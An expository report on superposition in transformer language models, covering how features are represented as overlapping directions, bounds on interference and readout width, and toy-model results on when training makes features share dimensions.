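# Superposition and selective activation of features in transformers

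## Neurons, features and the vectors inside a transformer

Superposition is a way for a neural network to store many properties of its input, called features, in a smaller number of dimensions. Each feature has its own direction in the space of the network's internal vectors. These directions overlap, but a suitable rule can still recover each feature's value, usually because only a few features are active at a time. Superposition matters most for transformers, the networks behind current language models, which appear to represent far more concepts than they have neurons or dimensions.

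Superposition is a central problem for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations a trained network performs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides that work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Many neurons, the obvious parts to start with, respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and have proposed superposition as one reason they occur.

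### The path of a token through a block

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It starts by looking up a vector of m numbers, the embedding, for each token in the text. The embedding is the initial value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, so what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

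The stream passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Attention layers move information between tokens using several heads that work in parallel. For the current token, a head assigns a weight to that token and each one before it, reads a vector from each of their streams, and takes the weighted average of these vectors. It then adds a transformed version of the average to the current token's stream. In the French phrase "le chat dort sur le", a head could carry information about the cat to the final "le", whose embedding contains no information about cats.

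The MLP layer processes each token's vector on its own, through a wide layer of neurons. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, write out the computation for a single neuron. Let x be the token's residual vector after a normalisation step that fixes its scale. Neuron i has a vector of input weights uᵢ, a bias bᵢ and an output vector vᵢ, all of which stay fixed once training ends. Its activation is

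aᵢ = σ(uᵢ · x + bᵢ)

and it adds aᵢvᵢ to the stream. The dot product uᵢ · x is large when x points in much the same direction as uᵢ. The function σ lets large positive values through and turns negative ones into zero (in the version called ReLU) or into something close to zero (GELU). So the neuron compares the vector with one pattern, produces one number, and adds its output vector in proportion to that number. The text affects how much of vᵢ the neuron adds, never which vector. Most current models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of x together, as *Prox* (2026) notes, but these also end in one number that scales a fixed output vector.

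After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding turns the token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

Every MLP neuron adds its output to the same m numbers in the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and every block adds another such layer. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, in a 50-layer model, the neurons before layer 25 outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

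Individual neurons are more likely than coordinates of the residual stream to mean something on their own, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). One could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or adds to it without changing the model's behaviour, so no single coordinate has special standing. Rotating the neurons in an MLP layer would change the result, because σ acts on each neuron separately. This is a reason to look at neurons, though it does not guarantee that each one stands for a single thing.

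### Features as directions

The field has no agreed definition of a feature. Gurnee and colleagues use the word for a property of the input that most people would recognise. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, concede that their notion "remains fuzzy". In this report, a feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate result, that the network itself represents. Possible features include "the text is French", "the text mentions a dog", and an unnamed quantity halfway through a calculation.

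The usual assumption about how networks represent features is the linear representation hypothesis. Take the activation vector h at some layer, for some token. The hypothesis holds that

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

where fᵢ is the strength with which feature i is present, wᵢ is the feature's direction, and n is the number of features. Presence is a matter of length: a feature that is twice as strong adds twice as much of the same vector. Features also combine by plain addition, so "French" adds the same vector whether or not there is a dog. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a version with a constant vector added and with directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. If the hypothesis holds, researchers can estimate how far a feature is present by projecting h onto its direction, and can insert the feature by adding that direction to h. An early example came from vectors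 for single words, where the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female vector landed close to the vector for "queen".

This assumption can fail. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, in which they represent some of them that way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly unfalsifiable, because it allows any given feature to be an exception.

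Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name the model, layer, feature and data. One of their cases shows how much the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello, then trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input) to recover the board from its residual stream. Probes for whether a disc was black or white were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent at the fourth layer. Anyone who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

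### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons and superposition are different things, though people often treat them as the same. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), illustrates the difference with a layer that has two neurons and two features, "French" (f₁) and "mentions a dog" (f₂), each either 0 or 1. In the tidiest arrangement, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), so one neuron responds only to French and the other only to dogs.

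If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, we get w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). The neurons' activations are then (0.71, 0.71) for French text without a dog and (−0.71, 0.71) for English text about a dog. Each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. For French text about a dog, the two contributions to the first neuron cancel and its activation is zero, so that neuron would be hard to interpret on its own.

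The two directions are still at right angles (w₁ · w₂ = 0), so both features can be recovered exactly. Projecting the activations onto w₁ gives f₁, whatever the value of f₂, and projecting onto w₂ gives f₂. The features look mixed only because their directions don't line up with the neurons.

Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition requires the directions themselves to overlap, meaning that each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with at least one other. It also requires that a single decoder can recover every feature's value to within a set error. The rotated pair fails the overlap condition. With five features in the same two-neuron layer, at least two of the directions would have to overlap, because at most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other.

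Gurnee and colleagues point out that if a layer's neurons respond to many more features than there are neurons, the average neuron must respond to more than one feature. They found such polysemantic neurons in the early layers of Pythia, a family of open language models, including one that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Superposition should therefore produce polysemantic neurons, but finding one does not establish superposition.

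### Ablation, steering and loss

Much of the evidence about features comes from changing a model's activations and measuring the effect, usually on loss. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. If loss rises after a change, the model is predicting the text less well.

Ablation sets a neuron or a direction to zero, or to its average value, to see what changes, but it can understate how much that neuron or direction matters. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each accounted for about half of the effect. Later neurons normally counteracted the verdict. Weakening the main neurons also weakened this opposition, so part of the behaviour survived.

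Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers often find this direction by averaging the activations on each of two sets of texts, say Japanese and French, and subtracting one average from the other.

### Six strengths of claim about a feature

A statement such as "the model has a feature for French" can mean several things, each requiring different evidence. Shi and colleagues distinguish six such claims.

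| Claim about the feature | What it requires for "the text is French" |
|---|---|
| Encoded | Some decoder, of any kind, does better at telling French from other text by using h than a rule that ignores h |
| Readable | A decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear one, recovers the feature's value to within a stated error |
| Identified | A method recovers the network's own direction for French, apart from its sign and scale |
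| Substitutable | The model behaves as before when a reconstruction built from the estimated features replaces h |
| Causally used | Removing or adding the feature changes the output by the route claimed |
| Part of an explanation | An account in terms of features predicts the results of tests that played no part in building it |

The table orders the claims roughly from weaker to stronger, but a later claim does not necessarily imply the earlier ones. For instance, a later layer may use a feature even though no decoder recovers its value to the chosen accuracy.

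To show that a model encodes French, it is enough for some classifier of its activations to beat the base rate on texts the classifier has not seen. Readability is a stricter claim because it specifies the type of decoder. A linear decoder can fail where a nonlinear one succeeds, so a poor linear score does not show that a feature is absent. Gurnee and colleagues restricted their linear probes of Pythia models to a handful of neurons, or even one, and still found single neurons that were active almost exclusively in French text.

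Even when a readout is very good, it can be unclear which property it detects, a problem called identification. The French neuron also fired on French names in text that was not French, so "connected with France" might describe it better. Researchers can look up the true feature directions in a toy model, but they have to estimate them in a trained one. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) estimated them with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units, called latents, out of a large set. They compared each latent's average activation on one language with its average on nine others. For most languages, one latent stood out clearly.

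In a further test, Deng and colleagues put a Spanish opening in front of a French or Korean noun. The Spanish latent became more active on the noun, and the latent for the noun's own language became less active. The latents therefore seem to track the language of the text more than that of the individual word. In six layers of the model Gemma 2 2B, however, the second-ranked latent for French was also one of the top two for Spanish, so it may well represent something broader than French.

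Substitution tests the whole set of estimated features together, not a single feature such as the one for French. Lindsey and colleagues built a stand-in for the MLP layers of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million latents. The stand-in did not reproduce the original activations exactly, so they had to add error terms on each prompt to make up the difference. Even an exact match would not prove that the stand-in reaches its outputs by the same steps as the model.

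There is fairly good evidence that models' internal representations of French causally affect their output. When Gurnee and colleagues set a single French neuron to zero in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, loss on French text rose by 8 percent, while loss on other text barely changed. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the rise was only 0.2 percent. The larger model may spread French over more neurons, or other neurons may compensate for the missing one. When Deng and colleagues removed the directions of the top two latents for a language from the residual stream, loss rose far more on that language than on others. They also steered models to continue a text in a different language, and in the French tests a plain steering vector succeeded 85 to 93 percent of the time across three models.

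Lindsey and colleagues went further and studied how a model arrives at a particular word in a given language. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In their account, the model separately represents the operation (find the opposite), the word to apply it to, and the language of the answer. They grouped and labelled the latents before measuring the effects of any intervention. When they swapped the latents that detect one language for those of another, the model answered in the new language, and the answer was still the opposite of "small". When they replaced the "opposite" latents with "synonym" latents taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. Both results match the account's predictions. However, the synonym swap worked only when the latents were set to about six times their usual activation.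 The account also has an important gap, because the step from "opposite" to "large" seems to work partly by changing which tokens the attention heads draw on, and the method cannot trace that change.

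## How a space can hold more features than it has dimensions

When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some feature directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up others. The size of the resulting error depends on how many features are active at once and on the readout, the rule that recovers feature values from the activation vector.

The mathematics is easiest to follow if we choose the directions in advance rather than find them by training. We assume that h = f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ holds exactly, that each direction has length 1 unless stated otherwise, and that the readout's designer knows the directions.

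### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a layer stores two features, f₁ ("French") and f₂ ("mentions a dog"), in a single number, h. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues work through the case where f₁ has direction +1 and f₂ has direction −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. They read f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

| Text | h | Readout (French, dog) | Total squared error |
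|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| French only | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Dog only | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The readout is wrong only for French text about a dog, which occurs with probability p², so the expected total error is 2p². Storing only French and always answering "no dog" gives an expected error of p. If p is 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 when the two features share the dimension and 0.05 when only French is stored. Sharing gives the lower expected error whenever p is below 1/2.

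A linear readout does much worse than the ReLU readout. A common measure of quality is R², the share of a feature's variance that the readout accounts for. For the ReLU readout, R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear estimate of French is p + h/2, which is roughly one half when only French is present and roughly minus one half when only a dog is. Since h varies as much because of dogs as because of French, R² for this estimate is exactly 1/2 no matter how rare the features are.

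Other vectors would avoid the collision between "both" and "neither". With h = f₁ + 2f₂, each of the four combinations has its own value. But French would then correspond to the values 1 and 3, and its absence to 0 and 2, so no single threshold could detect it. Adding more features with weights 4, 8, 16 and so on would also require exponentially fine precision. Shi and colleagues point out that if precision is unlimited, the number of dimensions alone doesn't limit how many messages a vector can carry. The relevant limits here are on what a particular kind of readout can recover.

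### Three directions in a plane

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colour as an example of three features in two dimensions. Red has direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2). The directions are 120 degrees apart, and the dot product of any two is −1/2.

We read each colour by projecting h onto its direction and applying ReLU. If only red is present, with strength t, the projections are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, leaving (t, 0, 0), which is exactly right at any strength. The same holds for green or blue alone.

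If red, green and blue are present in equal amounts, their vectors add up to zero, so white has the same vector as black and no decoder can tell them apart. Adding equal amounts of all three to any other colour also leaves its vector unchanged. For example, a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) has the same vector as a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3).

When at most two of the three are present, the vector determines the colour, but the ReLU readout may still get it wrong. If red is 1 and green is 0.4, the projections are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the readout gives a weaker red and no green. Searching through the colours that produce this vector gives the right answer. They all have the form (1 + c, 0.4 + c, c), and among those without negative amounts, the one with the smallest total has c = 0. This is a simple example of searching for the sparsest explanation of a vector, the third main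 type of readout after a linear map and a linear map followed by ReLU.

### Signal, interference and the least possible overlap

A linear readout for feature i takes the dot product of h with a readout vector vᵢ. The result splits into two parts:

vᵢ · h = (vᵢ · wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (vᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

The first part is the signal, and the sum is the interference. In a trained network, whatever the features do not account for adds a third part. A tied readout uses the feature's own direction, so vᵢ = wᵢ, while an untied readout can use any vector.

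Untied readouts can remove some interference. If w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the tied readout for feature 1 picks up 0.6 of feature 2. The vector v₁ = (1, −0.75) gives 1 on w₁ and 0 on w₂, so it reads feature 1 exactly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) construct a more extreme case in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. All the feature directions point nearly the same way, and each readout vector is almost at right angles to its own feature, yet the readout works. They add one long vector to every feature direction and a different one to every readout vector. These two long vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and to all the original vectors, so they barely change the dot products between readouts and features. This is impossible if all the vectors must have length close to 1, because each readout vector then has to point roughly along its feature's direction.

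When n is greater than m, some interference always remains. For directions of length 1, the total squared overlap satisfies

Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m

To see why, put all the dot products wᵢ · wⱼ into an n × n matrix. Its diagonal consists of n ones, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, because the vectors have only m dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues each equal n/m, so it is at least m(n/m)² = n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal gives the bound.

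The five directions of a regular pentagon reach the bound. Each has a dot product of about 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. The squares of these four numbers add up to 1.5, so the total for all five directions is 7.5, which matches the formula's 5 × 3/2. Arrangements that reach the bound, such as the pentagon, the three colours and the +1/−1 pair, are called tight frames, and their directions spread evenly over the space.

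The same overlaps determine a feature's capacity, Shi and colleagues' term for roughly the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. When all directions have length 1, a feature's capacity is 1 divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all directions, including its own. Each feature has a capacity of 1/2 in the +1/−1 pair, 2/3 among the three colours, and 2/5 in the pentagon. The capacities of all features add up to at most m.

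Dividing the bound by the number of ordered pairs, n(n − 1), gives a minimum for the average squared overlap. The largest overlap must be at least the square root of that:

largest |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest overlap, measured by absolute cosine similarity, between any two directions in a set. For 16,384 directions in 1,024 dimensions it is about 0.03, which is very little overlap. Adding more features hardly raises the bound, because it never exceeds 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions, or about 0.031 here.

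Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that untied linear readouts have the same minimum average interference, provided each readout is scaled so that its signal is exactly fᵢ. Without that condition, shrinking the readout vectors could make the interference arbitrarily small, but it would shrink the signal too.

A network can come close to this minimum without arranging its features well. Borobia and colleagues tested seven sets of random directions, and interference under the best linear readout was at most 1.0005 times the minimum in every set. A code that repeats the same m perpendicular directions several times reaches the minimum exactly, even though nothing can distinguish two features that share a direction. Borobia and colleagues also measured 40 matrices from trained systems, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders. Interference in these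 matrices was 1.006 to 1.20 times the minimum, and in all 40 it was higher than in random matrices of the same shape.

### Why sparsity and a threshold help

Shi and colleagues show that if n features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, even the best linear readout from m dimensions leaves at least (n − m)/n of the total variance unexplained. This bound is one half for two features in one dimension, as found above, and 94 percent for 16,384 features in 1,024 dimensions, however rare the features are.

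Linear readouts can still be useful despite this error, because most of it consists of many small errors on individual features. Suppose the feature directions are random and ten of the 16,384 features are active, each with strength 1. A tied readout gives values close to 1 for those ten. For each inactive feature, it gives the sum of ten small overlaps, some positive and some negative. This sum has a typical size of √(10/1,024), or about 0.1. The squared errors across the 16,374 inactive features add up to about 160, compared with a total squared signal of 10. The best linear readout reduces the total error by scaling all the values down, so that an active feature reads as about a sixteenth of its true strength.

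A threshold at 0.5 removes nearly all of these errors. An inactive feature's reading would have to reach five times the typical interference to cross it, and for a random set of ten active features, the chance that any inactive feature does so is below one percent. A ReLU with a negative bias has much the same effect. The bias pushes the small readings below zero, and the ReLU sets them to zero. The bias also lowers the readings of the active features, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues correct by rescaling the output.

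The threshold works only because few features are active. Typical interference grows as √(k/m), so with 100 active features it would be about 0.31, and roughly 900 absent features would cross the 0.5 threshold.

### Small overlaps do not guarantee readable sums

Large numbers of nearly perpendicular directions are easy to find. Garg and colleagues use a standard result that n random directions in m dimensions all have pairwise overlaps below μ, with high probability, once m is a modest multiple of (log n)/μ². For a fixed μ, the number of directions can therefore grow exponentially with m. By their formula, 16,384 random directions in 1,024 dimensions have at least a 99 percent chance of keeping every overlap below 0.22, which puts every pair at least 77 degrees apart.

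But a limit on pairwise overlap bounds the interference from only one feature at a time, and interference from several features can add up. If the limit is 0.22 and k features of strength 1 are active, an absent feature could read as high as 0.22k, and a present one as low as 1 − 0.22(k − 1). For two active features these extremes are 0.44 and 0.78, so a threshold between them always separates present features from absent ones. For three they are 0.66 and 0.56, so the two ranges can overlap. Most sets of three will still be readable, but the pairwise limit does not guarantee that every set is.

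Some collisions are unavoidable whatever the angles between features. Any m + 1 vectors in m dimensions can be combined, with weights that are not all zero, to add up to zero, as red, green and blue do. Borobia and colleagues prove that with more than m + 1 features, no choice of directions lets linear readouts with thresholds detect every feature correctly in all sets of more than about m/2 active features.

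### The width needed to read every set

Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a single linear map needs to recover every set of up to k active features out of n, with values between −1 and 1 and an error below ε on each feature. For a fixed ε, they found that on the order of k² log n dimensions are sufficient and on the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary, so the number required grows nearly quadratically with the number of active features.

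If every overlap is below ε/k, k active features can produce a total interference of at most ε. Random directions for n features have overlaps this small at a width of order k² log n/ε², which gives the upper bound. For 16,384 features, ten of them active, and an error of 0.5, this construction needs about 15,500 dimensions, only slightly fewer than the 16,384 needed to give every feature its own.

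The lower bound is harder to prove because it has to cover every choice of feature directions and readout vectors. The proof starts from the matrix of all dot products vᵢ · wⱼ, which has rank at most m and diagonal entries close to 1. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a matrix of low rank with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply this to every sufficiently large group of features, which shows that each group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that some feature receives this much interference from at least 2k others. At least k of those push its reading in the same direction, so the error exceeds ε when these k are active together.

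Adding a bias and a ReLU does not remove this limit. If ReLU(v · h + b) is positive exactly when a feature is present, then v · h exceeds the fixed threshold −b in exactly the same cases, so the linear reading already separates presence from absence. Garg and colleagues prove that this separation also requires nearly k² width. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU reduced the average error by handling the common cases correctly but still failed when both features were active.

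Searching for the sparsest explanation needs much less width. This approach comes from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. The standard method finds the feature values f that would produce the observed h and have the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, this recovers every set of up to k features exactly at a width of order k log(n/k).

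A common condition for "suitable" directions is restricted isometry, which requires more than small pairwise overlaps. The map from f to h must roughly preserve the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. This guarantees that two different sets of feature values, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce different h. If they produced the same h, their difference would be a nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzero entries that maps to zero, so its length would not be preserved. Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability at the stated width.

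This requires a more complicated readout. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) describes several step-by-step methods. One of them, matching pursuit, finds the feature that best matches h, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left. A single neuron cannot do this because it takes one dot product and applies one fixed function. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out a related procedure over several layers, but it is unknown to what extent trained language models do so.

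### Typical sets and worst cases

The k² requirement arises because the guarantee must hold for every set. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose ten features out of 16,384, so a readout that fails on only a tiny fraction of the sets still fails on many of them.

Vompa instead fixes one set of active features, draws the directions at random, and asks how often a tied linear readout is wrong about any feature by more than ε. The chance is at most δ if

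m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

With ten of 16,384 features active, an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1 percent, this comes to 1,200 dimensions, compared with 15,500 for the guarantee that holds for every set.

When k features are active in a space of m dimensions, the interference with any one feature is the sum of its overlaps with the others. Each overlap is around 1/√m in size. In a typical set of active features, the overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the total is about √(k/m), which stays small as long as k is well below m. In the worst set, they all have the same sign and the total is about k/√m, which reaches the size of the signal once k is around √m.

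Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved theorems for both situations. Their features are either 0 or 1, and their readout is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the feature values, W has the feature directions as its columns, and b contains a bias for each feature. Recovery succeeds if the output is positive for exactly the active features.

Their first theorem assumes that each feature is active independently with probability p. When the directions form a tight frame with sufficiently small overlaps, recovery succeeds with high probability if the average number of active features is well below m/log n. The bias subtracts the average interference plus one half, which leaves only random fluctuations to control. The theorem's constants are conservative. For 16,384 features in 1,024 dimensions and a 99 percent success rate, it covers an average of only about three active features, even if every overlap is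 as small as the Welch bound allows. The estimate for random directions above suggests that recovery would work easily with ten.

They give an exact test for the worst case. When a feature is absent, its reading is highest if the k features with the largest positive overlaps with it are active. When it is present, its reading is lowest if the k − 1 features with the most negative overlaps with it are also active. A suitable bias exists if and only if every feature's highest reading when absent is below its lowest reading when present. This condition is easy to check for any given set of directions, whereas comparable conditions in compressed sensing are hard to verify.

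The test confirms that any two of the three colours can be active at once, as long as each is either fully on or fully off. The pentagon allows only one active feature at a time. An absent feature reads 0.62 when both its neighbours are active, while a present feature reads only 0.19 when one of the two directions farthest from it is also active, so no threshold can separate present features from absent ones.

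For random Gaussian directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that the largest k for which the guarantee covers every set of k active features is, with at least 90 percent probability, between the order of √(m/log n) and the order of √m. Equiangular tight frames, in which all overlaps have the same size and exactly meet the Welch bound, do slightly better. They support a k of about √m/2 when n is much larger than m. One such frame has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, with every overlap equal to 1/7 or −1/7. By the paper's formula, this frame can handle every set of up to three active features. The paper also illustrates the recovery of one particular set of six.

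For typical sets, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, worked out exactly how much width a threshold readout needs as k becomes large. With random Gaussian directions and a random set of k active features, recovery almost always succeeds above a width of

k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))²

and almost always fails below it when all the features share a common bias. They compare this with the Lasso, a search that trades the accuracy of the reconstruction against the sum of the absolute feature values, which needs about 2k ln(n − k). If n = k⁴, the threshold readout needs 18k ln k dimensions and the Lasso 8k ln k. As features become still more numerous relative to k, the two requirements converge. So for typical sets, searching saves at most a constant factor in this range, while for a guarantee over every set it saves a factor of nearly k.

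| Readout | Active features | Width needed | Example: n = 16,384, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map, with or without ReLU | Every set | Nearly k², times a logarithm | About 15,500 with random directions |
| Search for the sparsest explanation | Every set | Order k log(n/k) | Depends on the constant |
| Linear map with a threshold | Random set | k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))² | About 430 |
| Lasso | Random set | About 2k ln(n − k) | About 190 |

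The last two figures in the table are rough, because their formulas become accurate only for large k.

In real text, features such as "Christmas" and "December" often occur together, and a trained network's directions need not be random, so neither a random set of active features nor the worst possible one is a good model. Vompa notes that such features can have similar directions, and that the interference between them then helps, because each raises the reading of the other when both are likely to be present. The same overlap would make an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July" harder to read correctly, since "Christmas" would raise the reading of "December" there too.

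## When training makes features share dimensions

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, but training doesn't necessarily lead to this. A network with too few dimensions could instead represent its most useful features well and ignore the rest. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to find out which happens and when. The modern account of superposition comes from this work.

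### A network trained to compress and rebuild

Elhage and colleagues used artificial data, so that they knew the features in advance. Each input is a list f of n feature values. A feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wf, and rebuilds it as

f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

The model is the tied readout with a bias and a ReLU discussed above, except that training now sets the directions (the columns of W) and the biases. The loss is the average of Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the squared error on feature i. The experiments varied the features' sparsity, their importance and the correlations between them.

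In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of different importance and only two dimensions. When the features were dense, the two most important ones got perpendicular directions and the other three got none. When each feature was active with probability p = 0.2, the four most important features formed two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the fifth still had no direction. At p = 0.1, the directions of all five features formed a pentagon. A feature can therefore have its own dimension, share dimensions with others, or not be represented at all.

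Sharing depends on the ReLU. Without it, and with uncorrelated features of equal importance, mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

Σᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. The lowest possible total is n − m, the limit for linear readouts given earlier. A network can reach this minimum by giving each of m features its own dimension and dropping the rest, so sharing dimensions cannot make the total any lower.

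With the ReLU, sharing dimensions can lower the loss when features are rare. Most inputs that contain any feature then contain only one, and the ReLU removes the negative readings that feature causes in the others, as with the three colours above.

The smallest case is the earlier example of two features in one dimension, now with values between 0 and 1. Suppose the first has importance 1 and the second has importance I₂, which is at most 1. If the network drops the second feature and always outputs its mean, the expected loss is I₂(p/3 − p²/4). If it stores the two as an opposite pair with no bias, the expected loss is (1 + I₂)p²/6. The pair is better when

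p < 4I₂/(2 + 5I₂)

For two equally important features, this means p must be below about 0.57. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, p must be below 0.16.

At the boundary, the best solution switches abruptly from one arrangement to the other. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change and found it both in their calculations and in trained networks. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01, training ten networks at each setting. Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for a version without biases and found another outcome, reported by Shi and colleagues. When both features are common and important, they can take the same direction, so the network keeps only their sum.

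### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To study larger arrangements, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. For each feature they calculated its capacity, the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. For directions of any length, this is

|wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. Across a range of sparsity levels, the fractions clustered around a few values, each of which corresponds to a geometric shape.

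| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The features divide into small groups, each in a subspace perpendicular to the others, so features in different groups don't interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions tend to form a triangle and a separate pair rather than a single five-cornered solid.

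The shapes deform when features differ, for example in frequency. In a pentagon with p = 0.05, making one feature more frequent pushed the others away from it, while making it rarer let them move closer. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite features, and the fifth feature was no longer represented.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that these neat shapes were partly specific to their model. Gradient descent often failed to find the best arrangement in two dimensions, so they trained each of those networks several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. The pentagons are the best solutions they found, and a single training run might well produce a different arrangement.

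The advantage of sharing itself is better established. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) studied a nearly identical network that replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. They measured how far the network can reduce the loss below that of always outputting zero. Without overlapping directions, or without a nonlinearity, the reduction is at most of order pm. With a cube, more than m³ features, and p below about 1/m³, overlapping directions achieve a reduction of order pm³, about m² times larger.

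### The fourth-moment threshold

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived an exact rule for which features share dimensions in a different toy model. Their network has to output Σ Iᵢfᵢ², using m neurons that each square a weighted sum of the features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a bias, which cancels the average error, the expected loss is

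(κ − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − Iᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here κ is the average of fᵢ⁴, called the fourth moment or, for features scaled this way, the kurtosis. The first sum measures errors in the response to each feature, and the second measures interference. A rare feature must take large values when active to have variance 1, so its kurtosis is high. That gives the first sum more weight, so responding to more features becomes worthwhile even though it causes some interference.

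At the optimum, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. This leads to a threshold λ, which depends on how many dimensions are available and on how important all the features are. If κ is greater than 3, the rule is:

- a feature with importance above λ gets its own dimension;
- a feature with importance between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ shares;
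- a feature with importance below 2λ/(κ − 1) drops out.

If κ is 3 or less, no features share. The m most important ones get a dimension each and the rest drop out.

A simple example is a feature that is active with probability p, equally likely to be +1 or −1 when active, and 0 otherwise. After scaling to variance 1, its kurtosis κ is 1/p, so sharing requires p below 1/3. At p = 0.05, κ is 20, and features share dimensions if their importance is between about a tenth of λ and λ. If the active values follow a normal distribution instead, κ is 3/p, and sharing is possible at any p below 1. Sparsity therefore matters through its effect on the fourth moment, and the level of sparsity required for sharing depends on how the active values are distributed.

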